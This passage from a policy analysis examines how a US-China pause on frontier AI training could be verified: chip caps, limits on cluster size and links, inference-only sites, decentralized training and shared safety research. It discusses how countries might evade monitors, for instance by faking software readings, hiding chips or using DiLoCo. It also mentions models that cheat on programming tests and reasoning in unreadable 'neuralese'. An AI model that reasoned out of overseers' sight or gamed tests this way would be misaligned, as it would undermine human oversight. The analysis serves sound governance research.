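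Governments then spent their money on ships that the ratio did not cover. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, and the leading navies built new ones up to the permitted size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, was needed to limit the total size of the American, British and Japanese cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets. A chip cap could similarly shift spending to rented capacity abroad, chip factories, or research into better methods.

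Japan's exit shows that a country can accept a ratio and later reject it. Its navy had wanted 70 percent of American strength and got 60, along with a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen many of their Pacific bases. Resentment of the lower ratio grew, and on December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the limit was still in force.

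The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for some 14 years. But Japan eventually rejected a limit of 60 percent of American tonnage, and a freeze at 80 units to 8 would give China only 10 percent of the American chip total. Japan also designed the battleship *Yamato* during the cap and built it afterward. Chip designers could do the same, so a stockpile cap needs some limit on how quickly each side may add chips once the cap ends.

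### Finding and tracking the chips

A cap on chips depends on an accurate count of the chips each side holds. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest groups of chips, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table compares the deadline they propose for each group with the time that group would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their treaty would allow for a training run.

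| Size of group, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registering it | Time needed to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the training times, so inspectors would reach most groups at about the time those groups could first complete a forbidden run. However, the treaty text requires each country to locate and consolidate every group above 16 within 120 days, which the paper's own timetable suggests is too soon for the smallest ones.

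Owners would first have to declare their chips, and officials would check these declarations against several years of sales records. Satellites can spot large data centres by their power lines and heat, and inspectors could visit any site that uses a suspicious amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters. Finding smaller groups of chips would depend more on whistleblowers, undercover operations and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Large data centres could keep operating where they are, under monitoring. Groups of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely.

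After that, each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Some of this has begun for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance.

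*Plan A* assumes that inspectors would still miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the United States held 80 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and China held 8 percent, the United States could hide 240,000 and China 24,000. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, China's hidden chips could together match GPT-4's training compute in ten days.

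Smuggling makes the assumption look optimistic for China. If smugglers have brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to find more than 96 percent of them to keep the hidden total down to 24,000, even if they found every legally bought chip. Finding that many may be easier than it sounds, because satellites can spot a large data centre whether or not its chips were smuggled. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. But Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let foreigners inspect military sites, and then even an honest government could not prove that it had no hidden chips there.

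The AI Futures Project thinks the danger from hidden chips is limited. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal, and around a 10 percent chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The group puts the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. The figures come from a model with many uncertain inputs. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group writes that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

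### Why Plan A lets compute grow

A tight cap would be expensive because companies want far more chips than they can buy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) writes that American AI companies "can't get enough of them". If a cap stopped companies from adding chips, those gaining customers would have to raise prices or ration use. Negotiators could exempt chips that serve customers, but the exemption would defeat the cap unless something prevented owners from later using those chips for training.

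*Plan A* avoids this drawback by not capping the total. Both countries would register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres, and all new chips would go to sites that the other side could audit. Compute could then grow enormously under supervision. The plan does set worldwide limits on the number of chips for different uses. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents could run consumer services that keep no record of users' data. The limit for services with full records would be 100 billion, or 5,000 times all the chips sold by the end of 2025, so it would hardly restrain a sprint.

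Another objection in the critique is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes over limits except bargaining between the two leaders. Kokotajlo's group replied that case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would still improve on the present situation, and said it would welcome a better procedure. The lack of a procedure would be a serious gap in a stockpile cap, because new chip designs would repeatedly force negotiators to revise the unit and the allowances.

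The plan guards against a sprint by making the growth reversible. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", which the other side could not threaten. According to Forethought's Tom Davidson, these reserves would preserve the shares of compute from before the deal: 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. By 2040, however, 35 percent of the chips in use would be in the United States, 20 percent in China and 45 percent elsewhere.

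Cold storage works like a proportional freeze that applies only after the deal collapses. While the deal holds, the American advantage over China falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. If both sides carry out the destruction, it returns to 10:1. This protects the United States from a deal that would otherwise strengthen its rival, but it also gives China a reason not to destroy American data centres after an American violation, since China's relative position would get much worse. If destruction fails or neither side attempts it, the two countries restart with everything they have built.

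The reserves would also become more dangerous over time, because after a collapse the old chips could run better methods developed over a decade, including published algorithms that regulators had banned.

### Holding back chips or holding back methods

*Plan A* holds software back and lets chips accumulate, whereas Davidson leans towards starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories while developers improve their methods slowly.

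Davidson's argument rests on how easily governments could undo each choice. If they start by limiting chips and find that new methods are producing models they can't trust, they can add chips and rely on scale instead. This would take time, but nobody would have to give anything up. If they start by building chips and find that they can't reliably monitor or disable them, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth vast sums. Davidson doubts that they would, pointing to Nvidia's success in lobbying against export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying data centres would be far greater.

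Scher and colleagues concede that because their treaty lets existing chips remain in use, a country that broke the rules might need little time to build a dangerous system. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

One argument for letting the number of chips grow first concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers with plenty of compute can get strong performance from very large models that write out their reasoning in words, which people can read and check. If compute is scarcer, they have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Davidson agrees that this is a major advantage of growth through chips, but he replies that someone will have to learn to align neuralese models eventually, and that chips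 accumulating in the meantime make it harder to go slowly.

Better methods also undermine a cap on chips. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, 16 hidden H100s can do what 144 could do two years earlier. A secret project can immediately use improved methods that leak or are stolen, but it cannot copy a data centre. Davidson suggests better security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised chips, though he expects these to solve only part of the problem. Growth in legal compute, by contrast, leaves a secret project further behind, so Kokotajlo expects one using smuggled chips to be unable to keep pace with the open projects.

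However, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that holding back algorithms while compute grows would make any later breakthrough much more powerful, since developers could apply it to all those chips at once. Another commenter, who had worked on the plan for months, prefers tight restrictions on the chip supply, with algorithms improving more slowly as a result. He thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

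For a pause of a few years, Davidson has the better argument. The alignment case for more chips concerns how AI should become more capable, so it doesn't apply during a halt on large training runs, when nobody may use extra chips to build a stronger model. Extra chips would help in running existing models for safety research, but they could also be used in a sprint. A cap can therefore hold chip stocks down during the pause and allow more once negotiators have agreed how training should resume. A pause lasting decades would be different, because improving methods would make small hidden stocks steadily more dangerous, and it would become more valuable to keep large, supervised projects well ahead of them.

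## Limiting training clusters built before the restart

A cap on chips limits a country's total computing capacity, but not where the chips are or how they are connected. A country allowed a million H100-equivalents could spread them over a thousand sites with ordinary internet connections, or wire them all together on one campus. Both would comply with the cap, but only the campus would be ready for a giant training run as soon as the pause ended. A treaty meant to prevent a rush into giant training runs therefore also needs a limit on training clusters.

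### How cluster size sets the warning time

During training, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ of its possible 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need at that rate for three training runs: one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty; one the size of Grok 4's; and one 25 times larger than Grok 4's, which the catch-up model predicts after a two-year pause.

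| Chips in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP (catch-up run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 990 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 99 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks | 1 year |

The times given earlier beside MIRI's registration deadlines are shorter because they assume nearly full utilisation.

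During the pause, the first column matters most. Inspectors who visit once a month would probably find a forbidden run on 1,000 chips still in progress. On 100,000 chips, the same run could finish overnight, so a cluster of that size needs continuous monitoring.

The other two columns show how a cluster limit would slow a sprint. A country whose largest cluster has 100,000 chips would need five months to repeat Grok 4's training run, and it could not feasibly complete the catch-up run. With a million chips in one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's run in two weeks and complete the catch-up run in a year.

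### Limits on chips and power at each site

Some sites have already passed a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 1.1 million, and finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If SpaceXAI used every chip there for one training run, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 minutes.

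Known Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000. Larger Chinese sites may exist, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. On these figures, a ceiling of 150,000 per site would require no cuts at either Chinese site but would force SpaceXAI to remove or disconnect more than 85 percent of Colossus 2.

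A cluster's power is easier to check from outside than its number of chips, because analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

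These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a site that appears to have 500 megawatts could have 700. An equal power limit would also favour the country with more efficient chips. Colossus 2 gets about 1,160 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Horinger gets about 480. The limit would also loosen over time as chips become more efficient. The record for power at one site doubles every ten months, but the record for compute grows faster, which implies that the largest sites get about 40 percent more compute from each megawatt every year. A power limit therefore works better as a check on declared chip numbers than as the main rule.

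Another reason to watch new power connections is that they can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. A half-finished building that already has its power supply is therefore much closer to becoming a training cluster than it looks.

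### How early a construction ban must start

Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a very large one takes two to three. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that actual times in Epoch AI's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

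Anyone drafting a limit has to plan for the fastest builders rather than typical ones. xAI finished the first Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reports that the fastest completed build took about four months and that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site would take 12 months. Colossus 2 went from no working chips at the end of February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October, less than eight months later.

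Large sites are slow to build, so a ban meant to stop their completion during the pause would have to start on the first day and cover sites already under construction. The five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list are all due for completion in 2027 or 2028. If a two-year pause began in January 2027 and the treaty banned only new projects, builders would finish all five before the pause ended. The largest site in the world would then have 2,263 megawatts, more than twice today's record.

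How fast companies can build determines when the construction ban may end. If the ban lapsed six months before the restart, a company that matched the build time of the first Colossus could have a new cluster of 100,000 chips ready at the restart. If the ban ended with the pause, the same company would need four months after the restart to build that cluster, and a gigawatt site would take about a year. If the first step in the ramp lasted longer than these build times, the construction limit would have to continue after the pause.

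Finke sees the same difficulty with any fixed expiry date, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse will use the final months to prepare. Its limits may therefore have to cover preparation, which makes them harder to enforce. Large building sites are hard to hide, though. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, so a four-month build would appear in about 40 of them, or fewer in bad weather.

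### Data centres that serve customers

A construction ban does not restrict existing data centres used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Many of these have the chips and network needed for training. Their owners could switch them to training by loading different software, which requires no construction that satellites could detect.

A treaty could allow inference and block training because the two use chips differently. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few. In training, many copies of the model process different batches of data. After each step they exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated, so that all the copies stay identical. Copies that answer customers don't need this exchange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and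 Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group of 128 H100s on its own would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more network traffic training requires than serving for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One set of its gradients takes up about 1.3 terabytes. A group of chips that completes a training step every ten seconds has to send and receive about 260 gigabytes a second, whereas 72 chips serving the model need at most about 1.4 megabytes a second.

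They also tested such a limit on two linked machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Answering text queries needed about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation, the most data-heavy service they tried, peaked at 700 kilobytes. They propose a ceiling of 1 megabyte a second, at which one exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take over 15 days. That ceiling works for their four chips, but they estimate it is slightly too low for a busy group of 72, so the limit would have to rise with group size.

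More seriously, the prototype is software running on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily fake the readings. A treaty would need sealed equipment at the edge of each group. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes such a device, which limits average traffic to what customers need.

Reinforcement learning is harder to block. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a data centre restricted to serving customers could do much of the work and send the results to a small training cluster elsewhere. In INTELLECT-2, a project by the start-up Prime Intellect, the chips generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. But the data centre would need regular updates of the model, and loading one breaks the traffic limit. At 1 megabyte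 a second, a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending new models through a server that the inspectors trust. If inspectors had to approve each new version, they could probably stop most of this training too, though nobody has tested that.

Another approach is to check what the chips have been doing. Devices called network taps copy the data passing in and out of a group of chips, and the owner commits to a record that it cannot later change. Inspectors pick random entries and rerun them on an isolated computer. If the declared model gives the recorded answers, and producing them accounts for nearly all the chips' working time, too little time remains for a large training run. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*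 (2026) places the recording at the data centre's connection to the outside world, so neither government has to trust the other's chips.

Link limits are closer to being ready for use than taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install a simple version in a couple of person-weeks, though making it withstand a government's attempts to defeat it would take much longer. Developers have built prototype taps, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems in splitting optical signals and manufacturing the equipment. It calls for a first demonstration at an existing inference site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and includes the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

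Governments could also use human inspectors until the equipment is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. This needs no new technology, but it would expose many more commercial secrets than a traffic meter. If neither side trusted any of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. That would also end the services the chips provide.

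### Training spread over many sites

A limit on each site is based on the assumption that a developer needs one large site. Epoch AI tested that assumption by designing a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. In the design, each site processes its share of a batch in about five seconds, and all the sites then exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. The exchange adds at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network costs about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

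No company has attempted anything as large as Epoch AI's design, but parts of it are already in use. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A treaty could count all sites joined by high-capacity fibre as one cluster. Epoch AI's design needs links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and inspectors should be able to find such links at declared sites.

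Newer methods need much less network capacity. With DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to several hundred steps before exchanging results with the others. Google DeepMind (2026) used a version of it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training over separate sites ran at about the same speed as training at one, while the conventional method was more than ten times slower. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the training compute.

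Developers could use DiLoCo to get around a limit on chips per site, but probably not a strict limit on the speed of links between small groups of chips. Google DeepMind's slowest link carried 250 megabytes a second, 250 times the ceiling that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their own machines, it cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts still set off the alarm. Further progress could narrow the gap between the traffic DiLoCo needs and the proposed ceiling.

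The last possibility is to pool many small computers over the internet. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest such training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. It calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. If a pause held the frontier still, the same growth would close the gap in 2.3 years. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much closer than the frontier. Templar, the largest network Epoch AI found, could have reached it in 13 days.

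Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training networks will reach frontier-scale compute this decade. A government could reach that scale more easily, because it could order the owners of mid-sized data centres to take part. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that distributed training produces. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated, since about a dozen companies would own most of the scattered sites. Having so few owners helps inspectors who have a good register of chips and owners, but it doesn't help them find a secret network.

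### Three ways to treat new sites

Negotiators could ban new clusters, allow them under inspection, or let companies construct the buildings but not install chips. The table compares how soon a country could train on its new capacity under each option, and what users of AI services would lose in the meantime.

| Rule during the pause | Earliest training on new capacity after the restart | Cost to AI services |
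|---|---|---|
| No new clusters | About 4 months for 100,000 chips, 12 months for a gigawatt | Demand must fit into existing sites, so prices rise or companies ration use |
| New sites for inference only, under inspection | Almost at once if the link limit is software, later if the fast cables are missing | Small for text, larger for images; slower model updates |
| Buildings without chips | Up to about 5 months for fitting out, plus any time needed to buy chips | The same shortage as under a ban, with money tied up in empty buildings |

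A ban is the easiest of the three to verify and gives the longest warning, but it would burden some regions more than others. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that users get faster answers from data centres near them. Regions that have few sites today would therefore keep getting slower service. A ban would also preserve the American lead in large sites.

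Empty buildings combine the drawbacks of the other two options, because they go unused during the pause and still shorten the wait afterwards. Epoch AI's figure of 150 days from finished roof to first operation includes installing the racks and network, so a company that did this work in advance could start sooner. Epoch AI reports that builders charge about $12 million for each megawatt of computing equipment a data centre can support, so a gigawatt site would cost about $12 billion before any chips went in. A company with that much invested in an empty building would press its government to end the pause. The option makes more sense near the end of the pause, once both governments have agreed when training will resume and on what scale.

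Inspected inference sites burden the public least, but how much warning inspectors get before a site is converted to training depends on how it was built. If a site has the full training network and only software restricts the traffic, its owner could convert it in hours. If it lacks the fast cables between groups of chips, the owner has to buy and install them first, and inspectors can see that happening. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could build sites dedicated to inference today with proven technology, although fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for many ordinary services. An otherwise normal site without the fast cables would be cheaper and more useful, but less secure.

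The methods for checking inference sites are still prototypes, so a pause that began soon would have to start with a ban on new clusters and allow inference sites as the equipment proved reliable. Existing clusters need the same treatment as new ones, because Colossus 2 could start a giant run without more construction. Their owners would have to disconnect the fast links between groups of chips and let inspectors seal the connections. Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to reconnect a site the size of Colossus 2, and negotiators would need one before relying on the delay.

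## Sharing safety research

Limits on chips and clusters don't restrict research methods, which could by themselves produce a ninefold jump after a two-year pause. A duty to share research would let both countries keep learning but require each to tell the other what it had learned.

Sharing safety research could give each country a reason to keep the deal, because a country that broke it would lose access to its rival's results. Gan's model suggests that matched safety research makes an agreement last longer. Sharing would also give both governments the same evidence when they decide whether training can safely resume. It could also prevent either country from ending the pause with methods the other has never seen.

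These aims need different amounts of disclosure. Two governments can study the same test results without knowing how each other's models work, but ruling out secret methods would require publishing nearly everything. The incentive to stay is also weaker than it looks, because a country that leaves keeps what it has already learned and loses only future results.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate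 from the systems they protect.

### Five levels of sharing

The table lists five possible terms, from least to most disclosure. The American and Chinese governments have discussed the second, and *Plan A* proposes the last.

| Term | What each side discloses | Who sees it | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety results | Papers and tools that developers choose to release | Everyone | It can repeat the experiments but cannot tell what is missing |
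| Exchange evaluations and incident reports | Test methods, results and notices of serious incidents | Government agencies | It runs the same tests on models it can use, and compares incident reports with its own intelligence |
| Matched safety programmes | Budgets, research plans, compute used and results | The other government's inspectors | Inspectors compare the plans with code and chip records |
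| Joint institute | Models, code and experiments used at the institute | Staff from both countries | Staff see the work there, but not what their governments do elsewhere |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research code, experiments and training runs | Everyone | Monitors from both countries log the work, and anyone can study the logs |

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July 2026 Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander, argues for a fairly modest exchange in which technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. The two countries would not trade concessions, so there would be nothing to enforce. That makes the exchange easy to start, but it also means that neither country would lose much by ending it.

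Even exchanging tests can be sensitive, because testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may involve knowledge that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think it is harder to cooperate on evaluations than on shared protocols or verification research. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Incident reporting, for example, needs a common definition of an incident and rules on who must tell whom.

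For a matched programme, negotiators must decide whether each country devotes the same amount of compute to safety research or the same share of its stock. Suppose the United States has 80 units of installed compute and China has 8. A requirement of 4 units each would take 5 percent of the American stock and half of the Chinese stock. If each had to devote 5 percent, the United States would do ten times as much of the research and China would receive most of the benefit.

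A joint institute would avoid that argument by pooling the work, but it would create new security risks. A participant could plant a hidden weakness in shared software or use the institute's chips for other purposes. Large scientific partnerships can also be slow. ITER, the international fusion project that includes several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A two-year pause could end before a new institute had produced much.

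### Plan A's total research transparency

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the second principle of *Plan A*, after buying time. The public could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret because anyone who copied them could run the model.

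Companies could train and experiment only in special research data centres, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure the logs were complete. One database would hold the weights and some of the training data, and no human could read it directly. Another would hold code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. All outgoing data would be copied to a public record and sent through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second, too slow to steal a large model quickly. The public could also buy computing time in these centres to run experiments on the newest models.

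The AI Futures Project argues mainly that openness would produce better rules. A regulator deciding whether a method is too dangerous now depends heavily on experts from the companies that want to use it. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes. The group also expects openness to reduce racing. A company that builds models to reason in neuralese loses the ability to read their reasoning, but hopes to gain an advantage over its competitors. If it had to publish the method immediately, it would have no advantage to make up for that loss.

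An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR could ask companies only questions with an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask them whether their models reasoned in neuralese, but not to describe their training in detail. Companies could also redact what they had disclosed, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss all the material. Treaty inspectors would have similar trouble if they could see only what they had thought to ask for.

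The AI Futures Project acknowledges that openness might discourage companies from running tests that could embarrass them. The METR employee concedes that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and expects a more limited system of outside audits will probably have to suffice.

A compromise might lose much of the benefit without keeping many secrets. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency. If research were done at secure sites, but researchers could come and go and auditors could publish redacted reports, about 47 percent would still leak. Confining the researchers to the sites might reduce this to 14 percent. The group calls these guesses very rough, but its reasoning is sound, because people can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it.

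### When safety research improves capability

Any agreement term that covers only safety research must define safety research, which is difficult. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model much more useful. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

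Measures of safety can have the same problem. A model that knows more tends to give fewer false answers, so a developer can raise its score on a truthfulness test just by building a stronger model. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can use such scores to present capability progress as safety progress. It recommends that anyone who introduces a safety test report how closely its scores follow general capability. A treaty could require this reporting and not count work whose only evidence of success is a test that larger models pass anyway.

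Sharing alignment research is also risky because a model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user with bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although it treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question. It proposes that alignment papers include a short assessment of how others could misuse the work. A rival government would also worry about military use, since armed forces want AI systems that follow orders.

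A safety programme could hide capability work without looking suspicious to inspectors who check only its purpose. For example, a laboratory might tell inspectors that it is studying why models cheat on programming tests. It writes 10,000 programming tasks, builds software to grade the answers, and trains small models on the tasks to see when they cheat. This is real safety research, and the laboratory publishes the results. But when the pause ends, it can use the same tasks and grading software to train a much larger model to program.

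If the laboratory had to share the tasks and the grading software as well as the paper, its rival could use them too. Sharing would then protect the balance between the countries, but it would not slow the restart. If shared research raised the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold, the 56-fold jump estimated for a two-year pause would become 100-fold for both countries.

Research on verification avoids most of this problem. A better way to prove how much compute a training run used doesn't make the model stronger, and both countries need to trust the result. Bucknall and colleagues see some risk that one side could build a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

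### What inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research. The paper starts from MIRI's draft treaty and leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Many of these checks would also suit a matched safety programme, where inspectors would have to make sure that researchers were not also doing forbidden work.

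Inspectors could learn the most about companies and chips that governments had declared. They could work full-time inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could check all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could register their research plans in advance, which would make it harder to pass off a deliberate violation as an accident.

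One of Scher's most useful checks for a restart is a review of the code for training runs on monitored clusters. A secret team might invent a method with a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors reviewing the code there could look for methods that were new since the agreement began. If the reviews continued after the pause, developers would also have less reason to save up secret methods for a sprint, because they would have to reveal the methods before using them in a large run.

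Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days at 40 percent utilisation, and they fall below the 16-chip threshold at which MIRI's treaty would require monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

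That leaves people as the best source of information about secret projects. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch the most important ones. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

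These methods would become less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but few human recruits who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems capable of research already exist when an agreement begins.

Checking compliance with a duty to share is even harder. Inspectors can confirm a published result by repeating the experiment, but they cannot show that a laboratory has published everything. Improvements in training data would be particularly easy to hold back because, as Scher finds, they may be difficult to detect even when inspectors can see the chips.

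### Published methods that nobody may use

*Plan A* would publish new methods but ban the use of dangerous ones, so it would gradually create a public collection of powerful methods that nobody was allowed to use.

Suppose researchers publish enough improvements to make training three times as efficient each year, but regulators approve only enough for a 1.5-fold gain. The gap between what is known and what is allowed then doubles every year. By adopting the forbidden methods, a country could make its chips four times as effective if it broke the deal after two years, or 32 times as effective if it broke the deal after five.

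Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that unused methods, like unused chips, make a pause unstable. Both countries know the same methods, so neither has an advantage while both obey the rules. But the first country to use them might get far ahead before the other could respond, so a government that feared its rival would do this would be tempted to break the deal first.

Davidson probably overestimates how quickly a country could adopt methods that nobody has tried at scale. As Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A country breaking the deal would have to find out which methods worked in a large run and which worked together. AI systems could speed up the testing, but they would still need time on large clusters.

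The AI Futures Project mainly proposes slowing the discovery of dangerous methods. *Plan A* limits the pace of algorithmic progress, and immediate publication reduces the commercial reward for finding something new. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because each country could build up a hidden collection of dangerous methods and would have to guess the size of its rival's. Scher and colleagues propose a more direct solution in MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid the research. A ban would result in fewer dangerous methods being discovered, but it depends on inspectors finding experiments that may need only eight chips.

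The length of the pause matters a great deal. In the example, two years of forbidden methods add a factor of four. This is serious, but smaller than the likely effect of new chips and permitted methods together. Over a decade, forbidden methods would add a factor of about a thousand. Open research could therefore be allowed much more easily during a short pause than during a long one, which would need strict limits on the research itself.

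### What each country would gain

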